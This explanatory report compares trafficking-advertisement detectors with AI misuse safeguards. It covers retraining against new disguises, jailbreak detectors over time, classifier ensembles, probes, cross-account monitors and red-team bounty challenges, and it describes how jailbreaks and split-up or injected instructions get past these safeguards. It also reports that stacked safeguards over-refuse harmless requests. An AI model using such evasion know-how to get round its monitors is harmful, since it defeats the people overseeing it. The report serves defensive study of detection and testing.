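The study concerns loan applicants, and the lender wants the qualified ones to succeed, whereas police don't want traffickers to learn how to avoid detection. The comparison is closer for independent escorts. A woman who wants to avoid being wrongly flagged can't tell whether to show her face, use a single phone number or stop mentioning travel. Without advice, she may remove something harmless, or disguise her number for privacy and look more suspicious.

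Researchers' objections to the hidden measure in Fable showed that AI companies have similar difficulties with honest users. An adversary can learn from a visible refusal, but so can an honest user, who then knows to rephrase the question, complain or use another tool. Companies can explain which subjects they restrict without revealing the exact threshold or every sign that their investigators use to link accounts.

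## Can retraining keep up with new disguises?

An adversary who finds a working disguise can use it until somebody updates the detector, usually by retraining it on examples that include the new disguise. Whether retraining is fast enough depends on how soon adversaries find another disguise.

### The loop and its delays

Someone first has to notice that the detector is missing cases, then collect and label examples. Engineers train a new version, check that it still catches the old cases, and release it.

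A retrained model needs to be checked on old cases because it can get worse at them while it learns new ones. Adversaries may then return to an old disguise, as the simulated spammer did in the study by Dalvi and colleagues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a check for GPT-6 Astra. The company tested the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that it had found in earlier rounds of testing. This tested the model's own refusals, but the same procedure works for a separate classifier.

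Suppose a new disguise appears every *T* days, all adversaries switch to it at once, and the old detector misses it entirely. If the whole update loop takes *d* days, the detector misses every disguised case for *d*/*T* of the time. With a new disguise every 30 days, that is two-thirds of the time for a 20-day update and one-sixth for a 5-day update. If *d* is longer than *T*, adversaries have moved on before each update arrives, and the detector never catches them. If the old detector still catches a share *r* of the disguised cases, it misses (1 − *r*)*d*/*T* of them over time. A detector that catches half and takes 20 days to update therefore misses a third of the cases instead of two-thirds.

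Labelling is usually the slowest step in retraining a trafficking detector, because a reliable label requires an investigation. Lugo-Graulich's 2022 results, for example, come mostly from advertisements posted before Backpage closed. If a case takes a year to confirm and disguises change monthly, the disguise will have changed about twelve times before the label is available. Expert opinions are quicker to collect, but an expert who doesn't recognise a new disguise may label the advertisement innocent.

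Once an AI company notices a new attack, it can have a language model write labelled variants of it within hours. Noticing the attack is often the slowest step, and nobody knows how long an unreported attack stays in use.

Updating a detector late still has some value. Police can run the new version over saved advertisements, although the victims may have been moved by then. An AI company can recheck stored conversations and ban users who misused its system, but those users will already have their answers.

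### Labels that anyone can supply

Engineers can retrain some parts of a trafficking search without confirmed cases. Most readers can tell whether "Amber" in an advertisement is a person's name, so a name extractor is much faster to update than a risk score. Li, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Person Names from User Generated Text*, paid online workers to mark the names in about 3,000 escort advertisements from two websites. They used the marked advertisements to build and test NEAT, the name extractor mentioned earlier.

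NEAT starts with a dictionary of common women's names and 15 hand-written rules, such as "my name is" followed by a proper noun. Each dictionary entry or rule has a weight of (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is how often it matched in the training advertisements and *c* is how often the match was a name. If "hazel" occurred 18 times, three of them as a name, its weight is 4/20, or 0.2. NEAT averages this with the weight of any rule that also matches. If no rule matches, the result is 0.1.

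A language model then hides the word and predicts 40 words that could replace it. For "Hazel is back in town", perhaps 30 of the 40 are known names, which gives a second score of 0.75. The average of this and the first score, 0.1, is 0.425. That is above the threshold of 0.1 that worked best in the tests, so NEAT accepts the name. For "hazel eyes", the model would probably predict "hazel" itself. A model can seldom predict a particular person's name, so NEAT then replaces the second score with −1 and rejects the word. To keep up with new names, NEAT adds words to its dictionary when they score highly enough.

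NEAT's F1 scores on the two websites were 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the older tool, TJBatchExtractor, an average relative gain of 19%. The paper's conclusion reports this as 19 percentage points, but the differences are 9 and 16 points.

To test the growing dictionary, Li and colleagues deleted a random half of its names and let NEAT look for replacements. NEAT added 48 words, which raised the dictionary search's F1 score by 11%. With the full dictionary, the additions made no significant difference. Random deletion also imitates advertisers poorly, because the deleted names were common ones. An advertiser who wants to avoid detection by software can invent a spelling and put it in a phrase that none of the rules match.

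### A field trained on old advertisements

Texts also change when nobody is trying to evade detection, because slang, emojis and websites come and go. This change, called drift, makes a detector's training data out of date. Freeman and colleagues point out that most research on escort advertisements uses data from Backpage. The data in IDTraffickers ends in April 2016, and Trafficking-10k is from 2017 or earlier.

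Freeman and colleagues list two newer collections. One has 1,810 posts from 2022 and 2023, annotated for extracting details, and the other is public and has over ten million advertisements from nine websites in the summer of 2022. Researchers can use these to update a model's vocabulary or its methods for linking advertisements. But to update a risk score, they need new examples of trafficking, which take much longer to confirm.

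NEAT's results hint that a detector can lose accuracy on a new website. Li and colleagues set its weights using advertisements from one of their two sites, and it scored four points lower on the other. The other site was not simply harder, since TJBatchExtractor did slightly better there. Detectors trained on Backpage may have lost accuracy in the same way when the market moved to other sites.

No published study seems to have measured drift in escort advertisements directly. The Alabama collection covers almost five years, so researchers could train a model on the first year and test it on each later year.

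Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this for jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which is far milder than the worst case in the arithmetic above.

### Training on the detector's own verdicts

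Piet and colleagues then tried retraining their detector without human labelling. Each week the detector labelled the new requests, and they retrained it as if all its labels were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless requests.

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | With its own verdicts | With human labels | Never retrained |
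|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| One week | Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

Retraining the detector on its own verdicts worked as well as using human labels when it had a month of labelled data and was retrained weekly, but brought almost no benefit with a week of data and slower retraining. If the detector passes a new disguise as harmless, retraining on that verdict reinforces the mistake. Longer gaps between updates let more of these mistakes into the training data.

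Self-labelling fails when an attack is very different from earlier ones. The retrained detector caught only 14% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 10% from another, both of which were missing from its training data. Training on police cases has a similar weakness if officers found those cases by familiar signs.

One solution is to find new attacks by their effects. When a request produces a harmful answer, Piet and colleagues' "active monitoring" software separates the reusable wording from the question and tries that wording with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the wording as a jailbreak. This method caught 79% and 51% of the successful automated attacks, although it did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. Trafficking researchers have no equivalent, because they can't run an advertisement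 to see whether it leads to coercion.

The good results for self-labelling may not last against a determined adversary. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates. Each day, the researchers picked templates at random, weighted by users' votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, and attached different harmful questions. Much of the drift therefore comes from changes in which templates were popular. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

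### Rapid response to a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed updating an AI safeguard from a handful of examples. They argued that companies should expect some attacks to succeed, watch for them, and quickly block all similar attacks. Their method assumes that the company can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it.

They tested six types of attack. For each one, they gave the defence a few successful examples, then measured how often new attacks of the same type succeeded. They also prepared a variant of each type that the defence had not seen, to imitate an attacker who modifies a blocked method.

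A language model first summarises how an example attack works, then writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The team generated 1,000 of these for each type of attack and compared five ways of using them. Retraining a small classifier that checks requests before the main model answers worked best. After retraining based on one example of each type, attacks of the same type succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and unseen variants succeeded 93.6% less often.

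The generated attacks accounted for much of the improvement. When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both tests. With 1,000 generated attacks per type, the average fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the attacks also helped, but less.

In another of the five defences, a language model wrote regular expressions, the text patterns that phone number extractors use. These worked almost as well against attacks of the same type but much worse against the variants, because a regular expression, like a keyword list, matches the form of the disguise rather than the harm behind it.

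Retraining barely increased the classifier's refusals of harmless requests. But the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the result. They also warn that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to exploit it.

Rapid response is also unsuitable when a single answer can cause great harm, since it starts only after an attack has succeeded. It should work better against a scam network that needs a chatbot every day for months, because an update in the first week would disrupt most of that work.

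### What companies report

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. The company said it could often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while a new kind of defence would take weeks or months.

The company tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. It split the prompts by date into an older and a newer half, generated variants of the older attacks, and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, though all the attacks came from the same exercise and may have had a lot in common.

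Anthropic tries to shorten the first step by paying $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work on many dangerous questions, and by hiring firms to watch forums and black markets. It forecast that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak of this kind would be available at most 10% to 20% of the time. For that to hold if a new one appeared every 30 days, the whole loop would have to take no more than three to six days. The forecast leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep private, which the company considered less likely to cause harm.

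A more public case came in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's hacking filters, and the US government responded with export controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company suspended the model for all users on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with a retrained classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The 19-day suspension included talks with the government, so its length doesn't show how fast the company can retrain. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique.

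Weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for ranking jailbreaks by urgency. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

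OpenAI has also widened its search for weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, it extended its safeguards to cover jailbreaks found through intensive automated testing. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May 2025, and OpenAI describes this work as ongoing rather than tied to a single launch.

### More false alarms, and faults that retraining can't fix

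Both of Anthropic's updates increased false alarms for honest users. In the 2025 test, the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. The new Fable classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If every new attack leads to a similar update, false alarms can accumulate even though each update looks worthwhile.

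The same could happen with trafficking detectors. If independent escorts copy a new disguise from other listings, a detector retrained to treat it as suspicious will flag their advertisements too. An AI company can measure the increase in false alarms by running the new classifier on ordinary requests, but to make the same measurement, police would need to know which advertisements are innocent.

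Correcting false alarms can take longer than blocking an attack. Anthropic spent several weeks on the biology update of August 2026 because it had to rewrite the rules and consult experts before it could generate new training examples. A company can produce labelled examples in hours, but it first has to decide what the labels should mean.

More training examples help little against some attacks, because the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs to detect them. To address this, Chambers and colleagues gave their network pictures of the characters in phone numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers with one that examines both the request and the answer. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one. The new rate was about half the old one, but even at the old rate, testers would have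 found only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

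## Do several detectors together work better than one?

If a detector misses too much and retraining doesn't fix it, its operators can add others that may catch what it misses. A group of detectors whose verdicts are combined is called an ensemble. An ensemble can do better or worse than its best member, depending on how it combines the verdicts and whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

### Any, majority or chain

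The simplest rule is to flag a case if any detector flags it. A majority rule flags it only if more than half of the detectors do. In a chain, a detector that needs few resources checks everything and passes only suspicious or doubtful cases to one that needs more.

In a hypothetical example, three detectors each miss 20% of real cases and wrongly flag 2% of innocent ones. The example assumes that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely. Under the "any" rule, which flags a case if at least one detector flags it, the group misses a real case only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But the probability of wrongly flagging an innocent case rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

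A majority vote of three detectors misses a real case when at least two of them miss it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.2 gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Here are the results for 100,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 involve trafficking.

| Rule | Real cases missed | Innocent cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
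| One detector | 200 (20%) | 1,980 (2%) | 29% |
| Any of three | 8 (0.8%) | 5,822 (5.9%) | 15% |
| Majority of three | 104 (10.4%) | 117 (0.1%) | 88% |

A majority vote among detectors misses fewer cases than a single detector and raises fewer false flags. The "any" rule, which flags a case if at least one detector does, makes sense only where a missed case does far more harm than a false flag.

All of this holds only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If all three search the text, one disguise may hide the same 200 advertisements from all of them. Both rules then miss 20%, as a single detector would. The "any" rule may even be worse than a single detector, because it can still collect different false flags from all three.

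Suppose one detector examines the text, another the photographs and a third the contact details, and advertisers learn to defeat the text detector completely. The "any" rule still misses only 4% of real cases, those that both remaining detectors miss, whereas three text detectors would miss every case. The majority rule misses 36%, more than either remaining detector would miss alone, because both must now flag a case.

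### How much the errors overlap

Most real detectors fall somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that examine the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of real cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

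If two detectors each miss 20% of cases, both miss the same case 4% of the time when the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. A second detector whose misses are partly correlated with the first's still helps, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.391. By a standard formula, *k* correlated votes are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so this panel had the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more models with the same correlation would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent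 votes can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single detector in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

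Using better models doesn't necessarily stop detectors from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The same problem could affect any vote among similar models, though these studies did not test misuse detection. For example, Zhou and colleagues' 16 job-advertisement classifiers all learned from the same kind of text and the same phone-number labels, so their vote could not correct a fault in the labels.

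### Matching advertisements to payments

Payments can connect advertisements that have different wording and phone numbers. *Backpage and Bitcoin* (Portnoff, Huang and colleagues, 2017) combined payments with writing style and contact details. Visa and MasterCard stopped processing payments for Backpage's adult advertisements in July 2015, so advertisers who wanted paid features, such as a place at the top of the page, had to use Bitcoin or post a cheque. Bitcoin's public ledger doesn't name the payer, but it shows which payments came from the same wallet (roughly, an account).

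The team collected 741,275 advertisements over four weeks starting in December 2016 and worked out what each had cost. It then looked for a Bitcoin payment of almost the same amount within a minute of when the advertisement appeared. This was possible because Backpage published a paid advertisement as soon as the payment appeared on the network, without waiting for confirmation.

Price and time alone rarely identified the right advertisement. Only 5,310 of 54,799 payments had a one-to-one match, while 47,785 matched several advertisements. To choose among them, the team used a classifier that compares the wording, grammar and line breaks of two advertisements. In a separate test on advertisers absent from its training data, the classifier recognised 89.5% of pairs by the same author and wrongly matched 1.1% of pairs by different authors.

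The researchers checked the method with 11 of their own advertisements, which they paid for from one wallet. Matching payments to advertisements by price and time correctly identified eight. Each of the other three payments matched two advertisements, and the style classifier picked the right one in all three cases. The test was very small, and the researchers presumably wrote all 11 advertisements themselves.

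Results for real advertisers were much less clear. The team found 30 wallets that each seemed to have paid for advertisements listing different phone numbers or email addresses. For 20 wallets, most of the links between advertisements appeared to be false. One wallet connected 17 sets of advertisements, of which only two seemed related. Even so, the team identified 15 probable owners, each with contact details that had previously looked unconnected. One owner had seemed to be five separate businesses, four near San Francisco and one in Texas.

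The team accepted a link as correct only if advertisements with different contact details had exactly the same title. If an operator wrote a new title each time, a correct link between those advertisements would count as false, even though payments are most useful for finding that kind of operator. The true error rate may therefore be lower than the measured rate.

But other evidence suggests that many matches were wrong. Of 47 wallets that reused the same address and had at least two one-to-one matches, only two had consistent contact details across those matches, and one of these belonged to the researchers. Portnoff and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that a middleman paid on behalf of many advertisers.

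Payments also cover only part of the market, since about 80% of the advertisements were free. An advertiser can keep payments from being linked by using a new wallet for each one, though police may still be able to get the advertiser's identity from a wallet company. The site chooses the payment system, so an advertiser can't change it as easily as the wording of an advertisement.

### A cheap detector before a costly one

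A chain mainly saves money. If it flags a case only when both detectors do, it will miss more than the second detector would alone. For example, a chain of two independent detectors that each miss 20% of true cases would miss 36%. Designers therefore set the first detector to send nearly anything suspicious to the second.

If the first detector misses only 2% of real cases but passes on 10% of innocent ones, and the second performs like those in the earlier example, the chain misses 21.6% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent ones. If real cases make up 1% of the traffic, the second detector has to examine only about 11% of it.

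A chain can also improve detection if it combines both detectors' scores instead of letting the second detector decide alone. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with weapons. They compared a probe, which uses the protected model's internal activity, with two separate classifiers of different sizes. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so none could do better just by flagging more.

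The probe and the larger of the two classifiers stopped more attacks together than either did alone. They also did better than the two classifiers used together, which took more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, which probably explains the gain. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations slightly, although equal weights worked almost as well. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a disadvantage that the 0.1% figure doesn't show.

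In a harder test, human attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on a chain of two classifiers. That is about nine per million attempts, the same rate as for the single classifier that checks the whole exchange. The final system, which starts with a probe, had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or about five per million. At nine per million, the attackers would have found about two, so finding one can't show that the final system is safer.

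The savings in computing are clearer, though not all of them came from chaining. The chain cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, and the rest of the design for a factor of about 1.8. The first classifier checked everything and used 77% of the chain's computing.

Replacing that classifier with a probe removed most of the remaining extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe could perform as well as a separate classifier that was 2% of the main model's size. Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, far less than its first system did.

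Google DeepMind's tests also show why a probe and a language model can work well together. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge requests for help with hacking and compared it with the probe they had selected for further tests.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
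| Misses attacks reworded by a language model | 20.7% | 42.5% |

When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either alone, although the error bars overlapped. Passing more cases to Flash than the optimum increased the error, presumably because Flash got some cases wrong that the probe had got right.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chooses the doubtful cases differently. It sends the requests whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second detector, then averages the two detectors' scores. In its tests, averaging worked more consistently than the alternatives. But if only one request in thousands is harmful, almost all the requests near the median will be plainly harmless, so a real service would need a different way to choose the doubtful cases.

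A detector that uses more computing isn't always worth adding. Alfano and colleagues compared their hacking probe with language models that used far more computing but caught fewer harmful passages. They note that the probe specialised in hacking, while the language models were built for general use.

### Testing all the layers together

OpenAI calls GPT-5.6's safeguard system, which includes several of the kinds of safeguards described earlier, "more than the sum of its parts". Checking such a claim requires testing the safeguards separately and then together.

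Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old language model. An automated attacker that knew about the safeguards tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, with three runs for each set-up. It succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model and 3% of the time when the only safeguard was a guard model, which is a separate classifier for requests and answers. Adding the other six safeguards lowered this to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

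The researchers then removed the guard model and tested the other six safeguards together. Based on the tests of each safeguard alone, they calculated that the attacker should succeed 47% of the time against all six. The attacker actually succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone, so combining them helped less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. The safeguards often failed on the same requests, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

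The full set of seven also refused many more harmless requests. Out of 100, the unprotected model refused 8, and the model with only the guard refused 26. With all seven safeguards, it refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had blocked or caused the model to refuse when used alone. Some of the safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, which can affect how the model and the other safeguards respond. The combined system refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests.

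In this test, the guard model alone was clearly the better choice. Current models and classifiers might give different results, and several of the safeguards blocked almost none of the attacker's requests at the thresholds used. The guard model was also less reliable against a second kind of automated attack, which succeeded 19% of the time. A new attack can therefore get past a company's defenses if it relies on one strong detector, but adding more detectors helps only if they stop attacks that the strong one misses.

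### Actions and other accounts

Detectors can also differ in which part of a conversation they judge. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated conversations with AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In some conversations, the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool.

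Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 and 0.99. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the malicious instructions, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A vote among several content monitors would probably have failed too. All the monitors were poor at identifying when a split-up request became harmful, which matters if the company wants to stop the agent in time.

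Some misuse, like the distillation campaigns against Claude, is visible only when several accounts are examined together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for hacking campaigns spread over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and software groups it with similar requests from other users. If a request looks suspicious enough, or there is enough weaker evidence across its group, a language model examines the related requests together. The table compares this system with a monitor that uses the same language model to examine one conversation at a time.

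| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At 100 to one, the cross-account monitor could catch 85% of campaigns while flagging 4.3% of harmless conversations, whereas the ordinary monitor had to flag 9.0% to catch as many. The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests because it rarely needed the second language-model check.

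Six testers then attacked versions of the monitor for two months, and the team used their findings to improve it. The team had designed the monitor to catch campaigns spread over several accounts, but it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack under different accounts.

Brown and colleagues used simulated traffic. The monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless conversations grew, and a large AI service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at the lower false positive rate of 1.47%, a million harmless conversations would produce 14,700 false flags. Some could come from students sending similar requests for the same security exercise.

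## How can a detector be tested on disguises it has not seen?

A detector can get a high score because its test contains the same disguises as its training data. Police and AI companies also need to know how well it will detect new disguises. This requires a held-out adversarial test, a set of disguised examples that developers keep out of training and use only to measure the detector. The result depends heavily on which examples they hold out.

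### Why a random split overstates performance

Researchers usually shuffle their examples, train the detector on about 80% and test it on the rest. This works well when the examples are unrelated, but advertisements often aren't. Suppose an operator posts five slightly different versions of one advertisement. If one version is in the test set, the probability that the other four are there too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the detector has almost certainly trained on a near-copy.

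Suppose the detector catches 95% of trafficking advertisements when it has trained on a near-copy, and 60% when it hasn't. A random split would give a recall of about 95%. If half of the trafficking advertisements that police later collect come from new operators, recall on those later advertisements is 77.5%. Removing only exact duplicates, as Saxena and colleagues did for IDTraffickers, doesn't prevent this overestimate.

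A random split also fails to reveal when a detector relies on shortcuts. For example, Zhou and colleagues collected only risky advertisements from some job boards, so a detector could score well by recognising the style of those boards. The test would not expose this, because a random split puts advertisements from the same boards in both the training and the test data.

### Better ways to divide the data

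Researchers can instead hold out everything from a later period, a group of operators, a website or a type of disguise.

| Split by | Training data | Test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Advertisements up to June | Advertisements from July on | Performance as the market changes |
| Author | Most operators | The other operators | Performance on new operators |
| Site | Some websites | Another website | Performance after advertisers move |
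| Type of disguise | Five of the six phone-number disguises | The sixth | Performance on an unfamiliar trick |

Splitting the data by time comes closest to ordinary use, because a working detector is always trained on past data. But no part of the detector can be trained on data from after the cut-off date. A language model trained on text from August may already have learned the slang in a July test set.

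To split data by author, researchers need to know who wrote each advertisement. They usually rely on phone numbers, so an operator with two phones can end up in both the training and the test data. Keeping whole clusters of linked advertisements together is safer, though a very large cluster then has to go entirely into either the training or the test data. Jailbreaks built from templates, like most of those Piet and colleagues collected, have a similar problem, because attaching a different question to a familiar template does not make it a new attack.

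Testing detectors on a website left out of their training data would have been useful before Backpage closed, when most detectors had trained on its advertisements. The name extractor NEAT did slightly worse on a second site, and the accuracy of a model that scores risk could drop more if it had learned the habits of one site's users.

The most direct way to test a detector on an unfamiliar trick is to leave one type of disguise out of its training data. When Chambers and colleagues tested with Unicode look-alikes that were missing from training, their best model recovered only a third of the phone numbers. A detector can also do well or badly depending on how the data is split between training and testing. Piet and colleagues' self-retrained detector did very well on a split by time but missed most of the successful attacks from two automated methods that it had never trained on.

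Researchers can leave each type of disguise out of training in turn, test the detector on it, and report the worst result along with the average. They first have to decide what counts as a separate type. If "sound-alikes" and "words for digits" are separate types, a detector can be trained on "two" and "four" and then tested on "too" and "for", which are barely different from what it was trained on.

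Stricter splits leave fewer independent examples. Lugo-Graulich's regression used only 75 cases, so holding out a fifth would leave 15 for the test. Those 15 cases might include more than 150 advertisements, but they would provide much less evidence than 150 unrelated ones.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 disguises and the detector catches every one. If each try has the same probability *p* of getting through, and the tries are independent, the probability of no success in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* with 95% confidence:

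*p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05,

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tries without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So 300 failures in a row put the success rate below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce a run that long less than 5% of the time. The first row applies to the 15 trafficking cases above. A detector that recognised all 15 might still miss 18% of cases.

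A success rate of 1% also adds up over repeated tries. Someone who makes 69 independent tries at that rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a chatbot user can make that many in an afternoon if the company doesn't intervene.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If testers write ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and all ten versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have made only 30 independent tries, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

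An even more serious difficulty is that the limit applies only to tries of the same kind as those tested. If one of ten kinds of disguise gets through half the time and the others never do, a test with equal numbers of each would give a success rate of 5%. But an adversary who discovers the weak spot will use that disguise every time and succeed in half of all tries. If the testers never thought of that kind, they will see no disguise get through, even after 3,000 more tries of the other nine.

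The test should also report the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything will never miss a disguise. The harmless examples should include difficult ones, such as advertisements from independent escorts who disguise their phone numbers for privacy.

### Testers who adapt

Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers, which check requests and answers for dangerous content, on a fixed set of attacks and against people trying to get past them. These people could change an attack that failed and try again, as a real adversary would.

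The fixed test used 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, some of which Anthropic had designed to get around classifiers. Anthropic reports that 86% succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4%, or about 440 prompts, still succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. The test doesn't measure how quickly a person could find another prompt that works.

To test with people, Anthropic first ran a bounty programme on a prototype, then opened a public challenge in February 2025. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject.

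| | Bounty programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Harmful questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Prize money | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

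Sharma and colleagues estimated the bounty hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unprotected model's.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept delivering text after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this, so testers need access to the complete system.

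The programmer Willison was disappointed that the company had made universal jailbreaks the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a person without expertise can't check the answers and needs help with nearly every step. That reasonably describes a novice trying to make a weapon, but an expert might need only one missing step. The criterion would make no sense for deceptive job offers, because a recruiter needs only one convincing advertisement.

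The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones than Claude did without classifiers. A difference that small could be due to chance.

In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a method that needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could search for weaknesses in one fixed system.

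The challenge system may have been no weaker than the prototype. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%. If each of the 183 people in the bounty programme had the same chance of success, there would still be a 58% chance that none of them succeeded. The true rate in the challenge may be lower, because exactly 339 people passed the first level, which suggests that Anthropic counted only those people as participants.

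Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also did nothing about users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

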